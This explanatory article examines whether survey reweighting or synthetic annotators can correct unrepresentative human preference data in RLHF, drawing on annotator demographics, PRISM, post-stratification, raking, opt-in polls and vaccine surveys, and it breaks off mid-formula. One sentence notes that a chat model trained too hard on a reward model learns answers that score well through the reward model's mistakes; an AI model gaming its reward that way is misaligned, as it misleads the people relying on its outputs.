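# Can reweighting or synthetic annotators fix unrepresentative human preference data?

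## Where does preference data come from, and whose preferences does it hold?

Preference data are records of which answer a person preferred out of two or more written by a language model. Companies that build chat models use these records late in training, once a model can write fluent text and follow instructions, to push it towards the answers people favour. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It relies on human judgments because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. A person who supplies these judgments is an annotator, and all the annotators behind a dataset form its annotator pool. Pools are often small and rarely resemble the people who will use the finished model. Some researchers hope to correct for that afterwards, with statistical weights or with language models that generate judgments in place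 of the missing people. How well either could work depends on what the preference records contain and who made them.

### From one judgment to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method for statisticians, uses one preference record as a running example. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, since political positions change. The person preferred the second answer. For training, the record is three pieces of text: the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

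To learn from thousands of these, developers need a link between choices and numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to another answer's score.

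Developers then build a reward model, which estimates r. They take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chat model towards high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the chat model close to its starting point, because training it too hard for high scores produces answers that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes.

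Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shorter route to much the same place. With that penalty in the objective, the best possible chat model and the scores determine each other:

r(A) = β · log(π(A) / π₀(A)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

Here π(A) is the probability that the best chat model gives to answer A, π₀(A) is the probability under the starting model, and β is the strength of the penalty. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so developers can replace the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with the log-ratio and train the chat model on the pairs without a reward model.

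In both versions, the training loss is an average over records, with no term for the person who made each judgment. As Liu and colleagues point out, the standard model assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. The loss therefore treats them as one person who is sometimes inconsistent.

The mix of annotators still affects the result. Suppose a population has two equal-sized groups, and 70% of the first but only 20% of the second prefer answer A to answer B. Then 45% of the population prefers A, and B ought to score higher. But if 90% of the annotators come from the first group, 65% of the judgments favour A, and a reward model that fits them well will score A about 0.6 above B. Nothing in the training run would look wrong, because the model has fitted its data correctly.

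### Who the annotators are

Early preference data came from small groups of contractors. Fifty-six contractors supplied the data for *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with the help of a browser, and five of them supplied about half of it. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI relied on about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which they presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They conceded that this group was "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models or be affected by them.

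*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) collects what these early papers disclosed about their annotators. Of the InstructGPT annotators, 53% were Southeast Asian and 17% American, three quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Anthropic's annotators from the same year all lived in the United States, 68% were White, and about 80% were 45 or younger. An unrepresentative pool is therefore not always too American. These two skewed in different directions, but both were disproportionately young and educated.

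OpenAI also selected its contractors partly on how often they agreed with its own researchers in a trial task. This is a sensible way to get careful work, but it also filters people by their preferences, which the data are supposed to measure. A careful annotator who wants different things from a chat model than the researchers do is less likely to be selected. A pool built this way could match the population on age, sex and country and still have unrepresentative preferences.

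These figures are all several years old, and the laboratories have published very little since. Chalkidis read the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found detailed accounts of annotators in 2022 and 2023 but almost none later. OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and its successors add nothing about how annotators were hired or selected. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not say whether these include preference data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their models more broadly. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque topics. The index changed its criteria and added companies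 between the two editions, so the averages are not directly comparable, but the 2025 average is low regardless.

Anthropic's recent documents are a fair sample of the public information about where preference data comes from. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the data for Claude 4 came partly from labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in. The system card for the later Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on crowd workers. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policy clauses, reproduces a paragraph from it that covers the workers' tasks, including choosing preferred answers, and the standards for pay and safety, but gives no figures on who the workers are. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic describes the goal of the later training stages as behaviour in line with Claude's constitution, the company's written statement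 of values. By that description, the standard is a document, and it is unclear how much any annotator pool still matters. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown.

The clearest recent account from a large laboratory of who supplied its preference data is OpenAI's, but it describes participants in a consultation, and who supplies the everyday training judgments remains unpublished. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, ranked four candidate answers to each of five to twenty prompts on contested subjects. OpenAI used the rankings to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It released summary demographics and acknowledged that the pool was small, that its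 staff had chosen the prompts in advance, and that participants had to read English. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) then released 986 of the prompts with about 15,000 criteria for a good answer, most of them written by the participants, and warned that the dataset does not claim to represent what all people want.

### What the public datasets record

Outside researchers can't fill this gap with public data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both its complete human preference data and the methods used to collect them. Some datasets are available separately, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes who made several of them. Peking University hired 28 internal annotators for its safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, had more than 13,000 contributors,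 of whom 89.1% identified as male, with a median age of 26. Chatbot Arena collects votes from whoever visits its website.

Totals like these can reveal a skew, but correcting it requires an identifier for the annotator behind each judgment and a record of that annotator's traits. Most public datasets have neither. A typical release, such as the roughly 160,000 comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022, consists of conversations with an accepted and a rejected answer. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether older annotators chose differently from younger ones, or even how many annotators there were.

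PRISM, the source of the South African example, is the best-known exception. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, in late 2023. Each person filled in a survey on their background and values, then held up to six conversations with models drawn from a pool of 21 language models. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, each linked to a detailed, pseudonymous participant profile.

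For the United Kingdom and the United States the team bought samples that Prolific matches to the census. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later experiment that builds on the dataset, puts them at 300 people per country, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Education, religion and politics were not among the quotas, and some skew remained even on the traits that were. Everyone else came from 33 separate national studies, which the team sized so that world regions would count about equally. The dataset as a whole still leans White, Western and educated, and every participant speaks English. (A newer dataset, Community Alignment, from Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, draws on representative samples in five countries, with 15,000 people in total.)

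Because PRISM records who gave each rating, Kirk and colleagues could check whether the choice of raters affects how models rank. They ranked the 21 models by the participants' ratings, then again for one region at a time. Google's palm-2 dropped four places among participants in the United States, llama-7b dropped seven in Asia, and mistral-7b gained seven in Africa. Some of this is surely chance, since random draws of 100 participants also reshuffled the top ten a good deal. Still, a developer could easily pick a different model depending on whose ratings they used.

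### What "unrepresentative" can mean

"Unrepresentative" can refer to three separate faults in preference data. The obvious one is that the wrong people made the judgments, as in the example with two groups.

Even when the annotators are representative, the prompts and answers they judge may not be. A perfectly representative sample of Americans comparing answers to coding questions will reveal little about how Americans want a model to discuss abortion. In PRISM, zephyr-7b ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects and much lower when participants could talk about anything, while claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. In practice, it is hard to separate the effect of the prompts and answers from the effect of who judges them. OpenAI's GPT models did much worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, and Kirk and colleagues suggest the topics, the participants and the task's incentives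 as possible reasons, but could not determine which was responsible.

Finally, a judgment may fail to measure a preference at all. Lambert lists several known distortions. Annotators favour longer answers, give too much weight to the opening words, and reward a model for flattering or agreeing with them. If all groups share these habits, a representative pool of annotators will have them too.

The two proposed repairs mainly address the first fault. Reweighting changes how much each existing record counts, so that the judgments of under-represented people have more influence on an estimate or the training loss. Because it relies on choices that real people made, it can't help a group with no annotators in the pool. A synthetic annotator is a language model instructed to pick the answer that a person with stated traits (say, a retired Catholic nurse in Manila) would prefer. It can produce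 any number of judgments for any group that someone can describe, but they represent the group only if they resemble the ones its real members would make.

Reweighting and synthetic annotators both need a target population, meaning the people whose preferences the data are supposed to represent. The data can't determine who those people are. They could be groups as different as all US adults, the model's current users, or everyone its answers affect. Liu and colleagues regard the central statistical difficulty of RLHF as choosing whether to estimate an average over everyone, the preferences of a subgroup, those of each individual, or a compromise that is robust to disagreement.

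An experiment in PRISM shows how much the choice of annotators can matter. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of 100 people from the US sample, had each panel choose its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited different groups in the sample. Panels made up only of White participants seemed to serve the sample as a whole slightly better than representative panels did, but they left non-White participants worse off. A developer targeting the average US adult could therefore use these results to defend an all-White panel, though a developer who cares about non-White users could not. Even the most popular model was people's top choice, among the roughly four answers they saw, only 45% of the time.

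## How do survey researchers correct an unrepresentative sample, and when does it work?

Once a developer has chosen a target population, the most direct way to correct an unrepresentative sample is to give some people's judgments more weight than others'. Survey researchers have done this for decades. They also have some questions with known answers, which developers of chat models mostly lack. Official records show how many Americans voted or got a vaccine, so pollsters can check whether weighting brought an estimate closer to the truth. Weighting sometimes helps, though often less than one would hope, and in some cases it makes the estimate worse.

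### Post-stratification

In post-stratification, a researcher sorts the sample into groups and compares each group's share of the sample with its share of the population, which usually comes from a census. Everyone in group g gets the same weight:

w_g = P_g / S_g

Here P_g is the group's share of the population and S_g is its share of the sample. The researcher gets the weighted estimate by multiplying each group's average answer by P_g and adding up the results. Each group then has as much influence as it would in a sample with the same proportions as the population.

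Suppose 1,000 annotators each compare a cautious answer to a medical question with a more direct one. Of the annotators, 80% are under 45, compared with 50% of the target population. Suppose also that 40% of the younger annotators and 70% of the older ones prefer the cautious answer. Without weights, its share is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46%, so it loses. With weights, each younger annotator counts 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 times and each older one 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 times. The cautious answer's share becomes 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 70% = 55%, so it wins.

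This costs precision. Half of the estimate now depends on 200 people, so a few unusual older annotators can move it a good deal. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a simple formula for the loss:

effective sample size = n / (1 + CV²)

CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. In the example, the weights average 1 and their variance is 0.5625, so the effective sample size is 1,000 / 1.5625 = 640. The developer paid for 1,000 judgments but got roughly the precision of 640 equally weighted ones. The loss grows quickly as the pool becomes less representative. If only 5% of the annotators were 45 or over, each would need a weight of 10, and the effective sample size would drop to 190.

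### Raking and inverse-probability weighting

Post-stratification is difficult when there are many traits to correct, because there are too few people to fill every combination of them. Two sexes, six age bands, five levels of education, five racial groups and nine regions make 2,700 combinations, so a pool of 1,000 people will leave most of them empty. A census also may not publish the size of every combination.

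Raking gets around this by matching one trait at a time. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, describe it as the standard method at the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and at many other pollsters. The researcher needs only the population share of each sex, each age band and so on, and repeats one step for every trait in turn:

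new weight = old weight × (population share of the person's group / its current weighted share)

Suppose the 1,000 annotators are 500 younger men, 300 younger women, 100 older men and 100 older women, and the population splits evenly on both traits. Weighting on age brings the younger and older groups to 50% each but leaves men at about 56%. Weighting on sex then brings men to 50% but moves the younger group to 49.2%. The researcher keeps alternating between the two corrections until both age and sex match the population.

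Matching the population on each trait doesn't guarantee a match on combinations of traits. In this pool, men are more likely than women to be young, and raking preserves that pattern, so younger men end up at about 28% of the weighted sample even if they make up only 25% of the population. When a combination matters, the researcher has to add it as a trait of its own, as Mercer and colleagues did with every pair of demographic traits.

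Inverse-probability weighting starts from each person's chance of being in the sample. If person i had probability π_i of getting in, the weight is 1/π_i, and the estimate is

Σ (y_i / π_i) / Σ (1 / π_i)

where y_i is the person's answer. Somebody with a 1-in-1,000 chance stands in for 1,000 people. In the age example, each older person in the population was a quarter as likely to become an annotator as each younger one, so the older annotators get four times the weight, exactly as in post-stratification.

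A pollster who samples at random knows each person's chance of being included. When people sign themselves up, researchers have to estimate it. Mercer and colleagues combined their survey with a dataset that mirrored the US adult population, and trained a model to predict which of the two each record came from. A respondent who looked typical of the population but unusual for the survey got a large weight. Such a model can account for many traits and their combinations at once, but small errors in the estimated probabilities can badly distort the weights. If someone's true chance of joining was 1 in 1,000 and the model estimates 1 in 10,000, that person gets ten times too much weight. Meng (2018) points out in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* that researchers almost never know these probabilities, even approximately, when people select themselves.

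### Conditions for success

All of these methods need at least some people in every group. An empty group is easy to spot, and researchers often merge it with a similar one, which means assuming that the two agree.

They also need ignorability, which means that within each weighting group, the people in the sample must hold the same preferences on average as the people outside it. The 200 older annotators must represent older people generally, at least on the question being asked, but the sample as a whole doesn't have to look like the population.

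Suppose instead that the older annotators aren't typical of older people. Perhaps those who sign up for online annotation work are more at ease with technology than others their age, and only 55% of them prefer the cautious answer, compared with 70% of all older people. The raw share is now 43% and the weighted share is 47.5%, but the true share is still 55%. Weighting has removed 4.5 of the 12 points of error. The other 7.5 points are the 15-point gap between older annotators and older people generally, multiplied by the half of the population that is older. Recruiting another 10,000 annotators in the same way wouldn't reduce this remaining error.

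The cautious answer loses even though most people would choose it, and a developer would see nothing wrong with this dataset. The weights and the effective sample size are the same as before, and the usual 95% margin of error, about 4 points either way, is far too small to include the true value.

Weighting can also move an estimate in the wrong direction by giving more influence to the least representative people in the pool. If only 30% of the older annotators preferred the cautious answer, the raw share would be 38% and the weighted share 35%, which is further from 55%.

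Ignorability concerns people who gave no answers, so researchers can't verify it from the sample alone. But they sometimes have good reason to doubt it. For example, OpenAI chose the InstructGPT contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers.

### Which traits are worth weighting on

Little and Vartivarian (2005) showed in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* that weighting on a trait reduces bias only if the trait predicts both who is in the sample and how people answer. Researchers therefore can't choose traits well just by looking for the ones most out of proportion. If older people are scarce in the pool but have the same preferences as everyone else, their scarcity causes no bias, and correcting it only makes the estimate noisier.

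They worked out the bias and variance for every combination and checked the results by simulation. In one set of runs, they drew 2,000 people from a population divided into ten groups, and about 52% of those drawn responded. They repeated this up to 1,000 times. The true average was about 26.4. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) with and without weights.

| Does the trait predict who responds? | Does it predict the answer? | Error without weights | Error with weights | Effect of weighting |
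|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly | No | 0.47 | 0.47 | Almost none |
| Strongly | No | 0.46 | 0.70 | Adds variance |
| Weakly | Strongly | 0.59 | 0.36 | Mostly cuts variance |
| Strongly | Strongly | 7.02 | 0.42 | Removes the bias and cuts variance |

The simulation was designed so that ignorability held, so the bottom row is a best case, but the pattern is still useful. Little and Vartivarian concluded that how well a trait predicts answers matters most, and how well it predicts who responds is secondary.

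Weighting can also remove some noise, which explains the third row. When groups differ in their preferences, some of the noise in an unweighted average comes from having slightly too many of one group by chance, and weighting eliminates that part. Kish's formula misses this effect because it treats all disagreement as noise within groups. In the example with 1,000 annotators, the formula gives an effective sample size of 640. A full calculation, which takes into account that 40% of one group and 70% of the other prefer caution, gives about 730.

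This matters for preference data because each prompt is effectively a separate survey question. Age might predict preferences about medical caution but not which of two sorting functions people prefer. The same weights would then improve the estimate for the medical prompt and add noise to the estimate for the code. Little and Vartivarian considered weighting only the questions where it appears to help, by estimating the error with and without weights from the sample and choosing the option with the smaller error. This was only a partial fix in their simulation. For a trait that strongly predicted response but not answers, the typical error was 0.62, which was better than always weighting but clearly worse than the 0.46 from not weighting at all.

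### Why more data doesn't help

Meng derived an identity that gives the exact error of an unweighted average:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The first term, ρ, is the important one, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the answer a person would give. The middle term depends on f, the fraction of the population in the sample. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of people's answers, so the error can be larger where people disagree more. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the sample was obtained, provided people's recorded answers are their real ones.

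The formula shows how little selection it takes to ruin an estimate. In the example where the older annotators are unusual, suppose the population is 250 million. The middle term is then about 500, and σ is about 0.5. The unweighted estimate was 12 points too low, so ρ must be about −0.0005. Almost anywhere else in statistics, one would round a correlation that small to zero. But a random sample typically has a much smaller ρ, around 1/√N in magnitude, where N is the population size. Here that is 0.00006.

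Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. The polls from the final weeks together reached, at a rough guess, 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. Meng estimated from a large election survey that ρ for supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005, which makes the average of 2.3 million answers about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400. In a tied race, a ρ of that size requires response rates to differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, with 0.95% of Trump's supporters answering and 1.05% of everyone else. The pooled polls would then put Trump at 47.5%, with a nominal margin of error below a tenth of a point.

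Weighting changes two terms in the identity. It replaces the correlation ρ with a weighted version, which is ideally smaller, and the middle term with √((1 − f + CV²) / f), which is larger unless all weights are equal. Weighting helps only if the correlation shrinks by a larger factor than the middle term grows. In the example with the unusual older annotators, the correlation halves and the middle term grows by a quarter, so the error falls from 12 points to 7.5.

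Researchers can't calculate ρ from the sample alone. Everyone in the sample has the same value, 1, for being included, so inclusion can't be correlated with their answers. Researchers can calculate ρ only if they have the true figure from another source, such as an election result.

### Weighting in opt-in polls

Opt-in samples consist of people who signed up online to take surveys, usually for a small reward. They are probably the closest thing in polling to a pool of paid annotators. Mercer and colleagues tested weighting on more than 30,000 interviews from such samples, which three vendors conducted in the summer of 2016. The questionnaire included 24 questions that also appear in high-quality federal surveys, on subjects such as voting, smoking, household size and food stamps. The federal figures contain errors too, but they are a reasonable standard for comparison.

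Before weighting, the opt-in estimates were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. Weighting on age, sex, race, education and region reduced the average error to 7.6 points. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity reduced it to 6 points with the most effective procedure, about 30% less than without weighting.

The choice of traits mattered much more than the choice of method. Adding the political traits cut the average error by a further 1.4 points. Complex alternatives to raking never gained more than 0.3 points over it. These included inverse-probability weighting, and matching, which pairs each member of a representative target sample with the most similar respondent and discards the rest. (The team didn't test multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, the method behind a well-known election forecast from a poll of Xbox users.)

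Sample size mattered even less. Going from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews shrank the margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average error after raking stayed at 6.3 points. Meng's identity would predict this for a sample whose defects stay the same as it grows.

How much weighting helped depended on the question. On political engagement, the unweighted estimates were off by 22.3 points, because people who take surveys for fun or money also vote a lot, or say they do. Weighting on demographics reduced the error to 19.4 points. Weighting on political traits reduced it to 10.6, presumably because voter registration is closely related to voting. Registration met Little and Vartivarian's condition because it predicted both who was in the sample and how they answered.

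Weighting made the results on personal finances worse. The respondents were poorer than the public but also better educated. The weights corrected for education but not income, so they gave more weight to people with less schooling, who tend to earn less, and the sample became poorer still. A developer could easily repeat this mistake by weighting annotators on the traits it happened to record when a different trait drives their preferences.

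Slides from a 2017 talk by Mercer at NISS, a US statistics institute, cite an earlier study in which weighting also made errors larger in 12 of 17 online samples.

Accuracy also varied widely by group, and estimates for Hispanic adults had the largest errors both before and after weighting. They were still off by 10.5 points after raking on demographics and politics, and by 9.8 points with the most elaborate combination of methods. Weighting is supposed to help groups like this one, but correcting the share of Hispanic adults in the sample did not make those sampled representative of Hispanic adults as a whole.

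The survey's opinion questions are closer to preference data, but there were no official figures to check them against. Adding political traits to the weights lowered support for the Affordable Care Act from 51% to 46%, and the share who saw a lot of discrimination against Black people from 58% to 55%. The share who thought the economy unfairly favours the powerful stayed at 72%. The new results on partisan questions agreed better with other polls, so the changes were probably improvements. But a five-point change after reweighting doesn't by itself show which figure is right.

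### People who aren't who they claim to be

Weighting relies on people describing themselves truthfully, and in opt-in surveys many don't. For *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) surveyed 11,114 people who said they were US adults and included four questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no. Of these respondents, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920, and 18% said yes to at least one of the four questions.

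These respondents mostly want to finish quickly and collect the reward, and many say yes to nearly everything. In a 2023 Pew study, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, many of them about rare experiences, compared with 1% to 2% in panels recruited by random sampling. The share was highest among opt-in respondents who claimed to be under 30 (15%) or Hispanic (19%). Mercer attributes this to bogus respondents claiming to belong to these groups, perhaps because researchers often look for such people, and says that actual young or Hispanic people are no worse at taking surveys. Pew reports in an appendix that errors in the 2023 study were nearly twice as large for these two groups as for the general population.

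The best-known example of the damage is a December 2023 poll by The Economist and YouGov, which appeared to show that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). UnHerd reported that Pew's figure for the same age group was closer to 3%.

Weights can make this worse, because they give extra influence to anyone who claims to be in an under-represented group. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population but 5% of the pool, so each member gets a weight of 4. If a quarter of its supposed members are impostors who choose between answers at random, a real 80% preference for one answer will appear as 72.5%, and each impostor will count four times as much as an average annotator. Paid annotators have the same incentive to misdescribe themselves and click quickly, though their rate of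 bogus answers may be very different.

Screening people out before weighting helps somewhat. When Mercer dropped everyone who failed a trap question, the share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions fell from 7% to 1%. A commercial screening service cut that share to 2% but flagged almost half of all respondents. Matching names and addresses to voter records kept only 36% of the sample and raised the share to 12%. People who declined to give their address were more honest on average than people who agreed.

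All three kinds of screening also slightly increased the survey's overestimate of Democratic support in the 2024 election. Bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump, so their answers had offset some of the sample's Democratic lean. Correcting one error can therefore make an estimate less accurate if that error was offsetting another.

### The vaccine surveys

The pandemic allowed an unusually clean test of survey accuracy, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted vaccinations while several surveys asked about them. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three of these surveys in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran one through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 per wave,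 and a survey by Axios and the polling company Ipsos had about 1,000.

By mid-May 2021, weighted estimates of the share of adults with at least one vaccine dose were 17 points too high in the Facebook survey and 14 points too high in the Census Bureau's. The Axios-Ipsos estimate was off by 4.2 points, and its margin of error included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. Kish's formula would give the Facebook survey an effective sample size of roughly 170,000 a week. After also accounting for bias, Bradley and colleagues estimated that its effective sample size in April was less than 10.

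Some of the failure was due to a poor choice of weights. The Facebook survey adjusted for age, gender and state, but not for education or race. After weighting, 21% of its respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of US adults, and less educated people were less likely to be vaccinated. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Census Bureau's survey weighted on both education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high. Within education and racial groups, respondents must have been more vaccinated than nonrespondents, unless many of them misreported. Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics and rural residence contributed. Neither of the two large surveys asked about party, and neither weighted on geography below the state level.

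They also separated the effect of the weights from the effect of recruitment. They reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave from March 2021 using only age and gender, as a stand-in for the Facebook survey's scheme. Its error rose from one point to two, while the Facebook survey's error at the time was 11 points. Because the small survey was still far more accurate with similarly crude weights, most of the difference must have come from whom each survey reached. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses, and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. The Facebook survey could reach only active Facebook users, and weighting cannot correct for leaving out people who had no chance of taking part.

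Small surveys aren't necessarily accurate. Of three other small or medium-sized online surveys the team examined, two missed the CDC's figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys differed significantly from the official vaccination rate for adults under 60, with a median error of 9.8 points. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that the weighted Facebook survey was off by 37 points on average, compared with 14 for a designed survey about a tenth of its size.

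Reinhart and Tibshirani, designers of the American Facebook survey, accept in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that it overestimated vaccination, but they think Bradley and colleagues judged it by the wrong standard. They argue that the survey was meant to detect changes over time and differences between places, and that a constant bias has little effect on either. By early May, its ranking of the states agreed well with the CDC's, with a rank correlation of 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. Even in late March, when the states were hard to tell apart and the correlation was low, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank them as well. They also object that Meng's ρ loses its meaning if people misreport their vaccinations, because it then mixes false answers with biased selection.

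This seems right for rankings, and it bears on preference data because a developer often cares more about which answer people prefer than about the exact percentage. But the bias has to be roughly the same for everything being ranked. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the speed of the vaccine rollout. In the example with unusual older annotators, the error specifically affects cautious answers. If that held across many prompts, cautious answers would keep losing to direct ones that fewer people want.

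Since June 2021, the AP-NORC panel has weighted its COVID-19 surveys to the CDC's vaccination count, which eliminates the error in the vaccinated share by design. Doing the same for preference data would require an official count of something closely related to what people want from a chat model, and no agency collects one.

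## Do the traits used for weighting predict what people prefer in AI answers?

As in any survey, weighting annotators by age, race or education removes bias only if these traits predict both who joins the pool and how people answer. It is hard to settle whether they predict preferences between AI answers. Some studies find that demographic groups judge text differently, while others find that a person's demographics barely help predict their judgments. Both findings can be true, and weighting depends only on the differences between groups.

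### Differences between groups

The largest direct test comes from Prolific, the platform that supplied PRISM's participants. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom talk to two anonymous models at once and pick the better one or declare a tie. The researchers then ranked 28 models, most of them from 2025, within each age, ethnic and political group. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's magistral-medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

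Age therefore seems to matter for chat preferences, and annotator pools have been badly skewed on age. But ranks can make small differences look large. Petrova and colleagues could not statistically separate many of the lower-ranked models, so a slight change in preferences could move one of them several places.

Ratings on a fixed scale show the size of the differences more clearly. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) built the POPQUORN dataset with American annotators who matched the population on sex, age and race. In one task, 262 of them rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, from 1 to 5. Compared with Asian annotators' scores for the same comment, Black annotators' scores were on average 0.18 points higher, White annotators' were 0.10 points lower and Hispanic annotators' were 0.41 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 gave scores 0.31 points higher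 than the youngest annotators. Scores hardly differed by sex or level of education.

The reported margins of error understate the uncertainty in these estimates. The analysis allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some people being more sensitive than others. If one unusually sensitive person rated 50 comments, those ratings counted as 50 separate pieces of evidence about that person's group. Each age band also had only about 25 people. Annotators in their late fifties didn't differ from the youngest ones, and those over 65 differed by only 0.12 points, so the jump at 60 to 64 may be due to a few individuals.

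Reddit comments are also not AI answers. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the judgments used in safety training. It had 100 people rate how harmful the same 150 prompts to an AI model were, from 0 to 100. More educated, male and liberal annotators tended to see less harm, while race and income had no clear effect of their own. In POPQUORN, by contrast, race mattered, but education and the difference between men and women did not. A developer who chooses weights for one kind of judgment can't assume that they will suit another.

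### Predicting one person's judgments

Inferring something about an individual from the average of their group is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested how much group membership reveals about individual annotators. The researchers started with a model that has a separate output layer for each of 5,002 people and predicts whether that person will call a comment toxic. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random.

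The real groups did no better than the random ones. For men, the accuracy score (macro F1, where 100 is perfect) was 67.7 with real gender groups, 67.6 with random groups and 68.0 with no groups. No difference was statistically significant for any group.

An objection to this test is that the model had already learned from about 20 ratings by each person. If older people are stricter, an older person's past ratings will already be strict, so knowing their age won't improve the prediction. But a developer who reweights a pool wants to know the preferences of people who have never rated anything.

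In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict the ratings of 2,614 people on five tasks, including offensiveness in POPQUORN. Adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people whose other ratings were in the training data. But the improvement came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so their traits could serve to identify them. For people who were not in the training data, demographics gave a negligible improvement over the text alone.

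*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) measured how much of the variation in ratings a simple regression on annotators' traits could explain. Across ten sets of ratings, the traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation. For POPQUORN, they explained 2.9% for offensiveness and 1.4% for the politeness of emails. A similar regression that also included people's attitudes and behaviour explained 72% of the variation in how Americans said they voted in the 2012 presidential election.

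These percentages slightly understate the role of traits, because some comments are more offensive to everyone, and annotators' traits can't explain that part of the variation. Differences between comments account for 29% of the variation in the offensiveness ratings, and demographics explain about 4% of the remaining 71%. Li and colleagues make the same point about PluriHarms, where annotators' traits explained 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when the traits could interact. Even after adjusting for differences between texts, most disagreement is between people with similar demographics.

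### How small differences can matter for an average

Suppose a population is half younger and half older, and that 46% of younger people and 58% of older people prefer a cautious answer. Age then explains only 1.4% of the variation in preferences, about as much as demographics explain in the politeness ratings. Knowing someone's age also does little to help predict their preference. Always guessing "cautious" would be right 52% of the time, and the best guesses based on age would be right 56% of the time.

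Now suppose that 80% of the annotators are younger. The cautious answer gets 48.4% of their votes and loses, even though 52% of the population prefers it. Weighting on age corrects this, provided that the annotators in each age group are typical of it. With two groups, the size of the correction is

weighted share − raw share = (P_older − S_older) × (older average − younger average)

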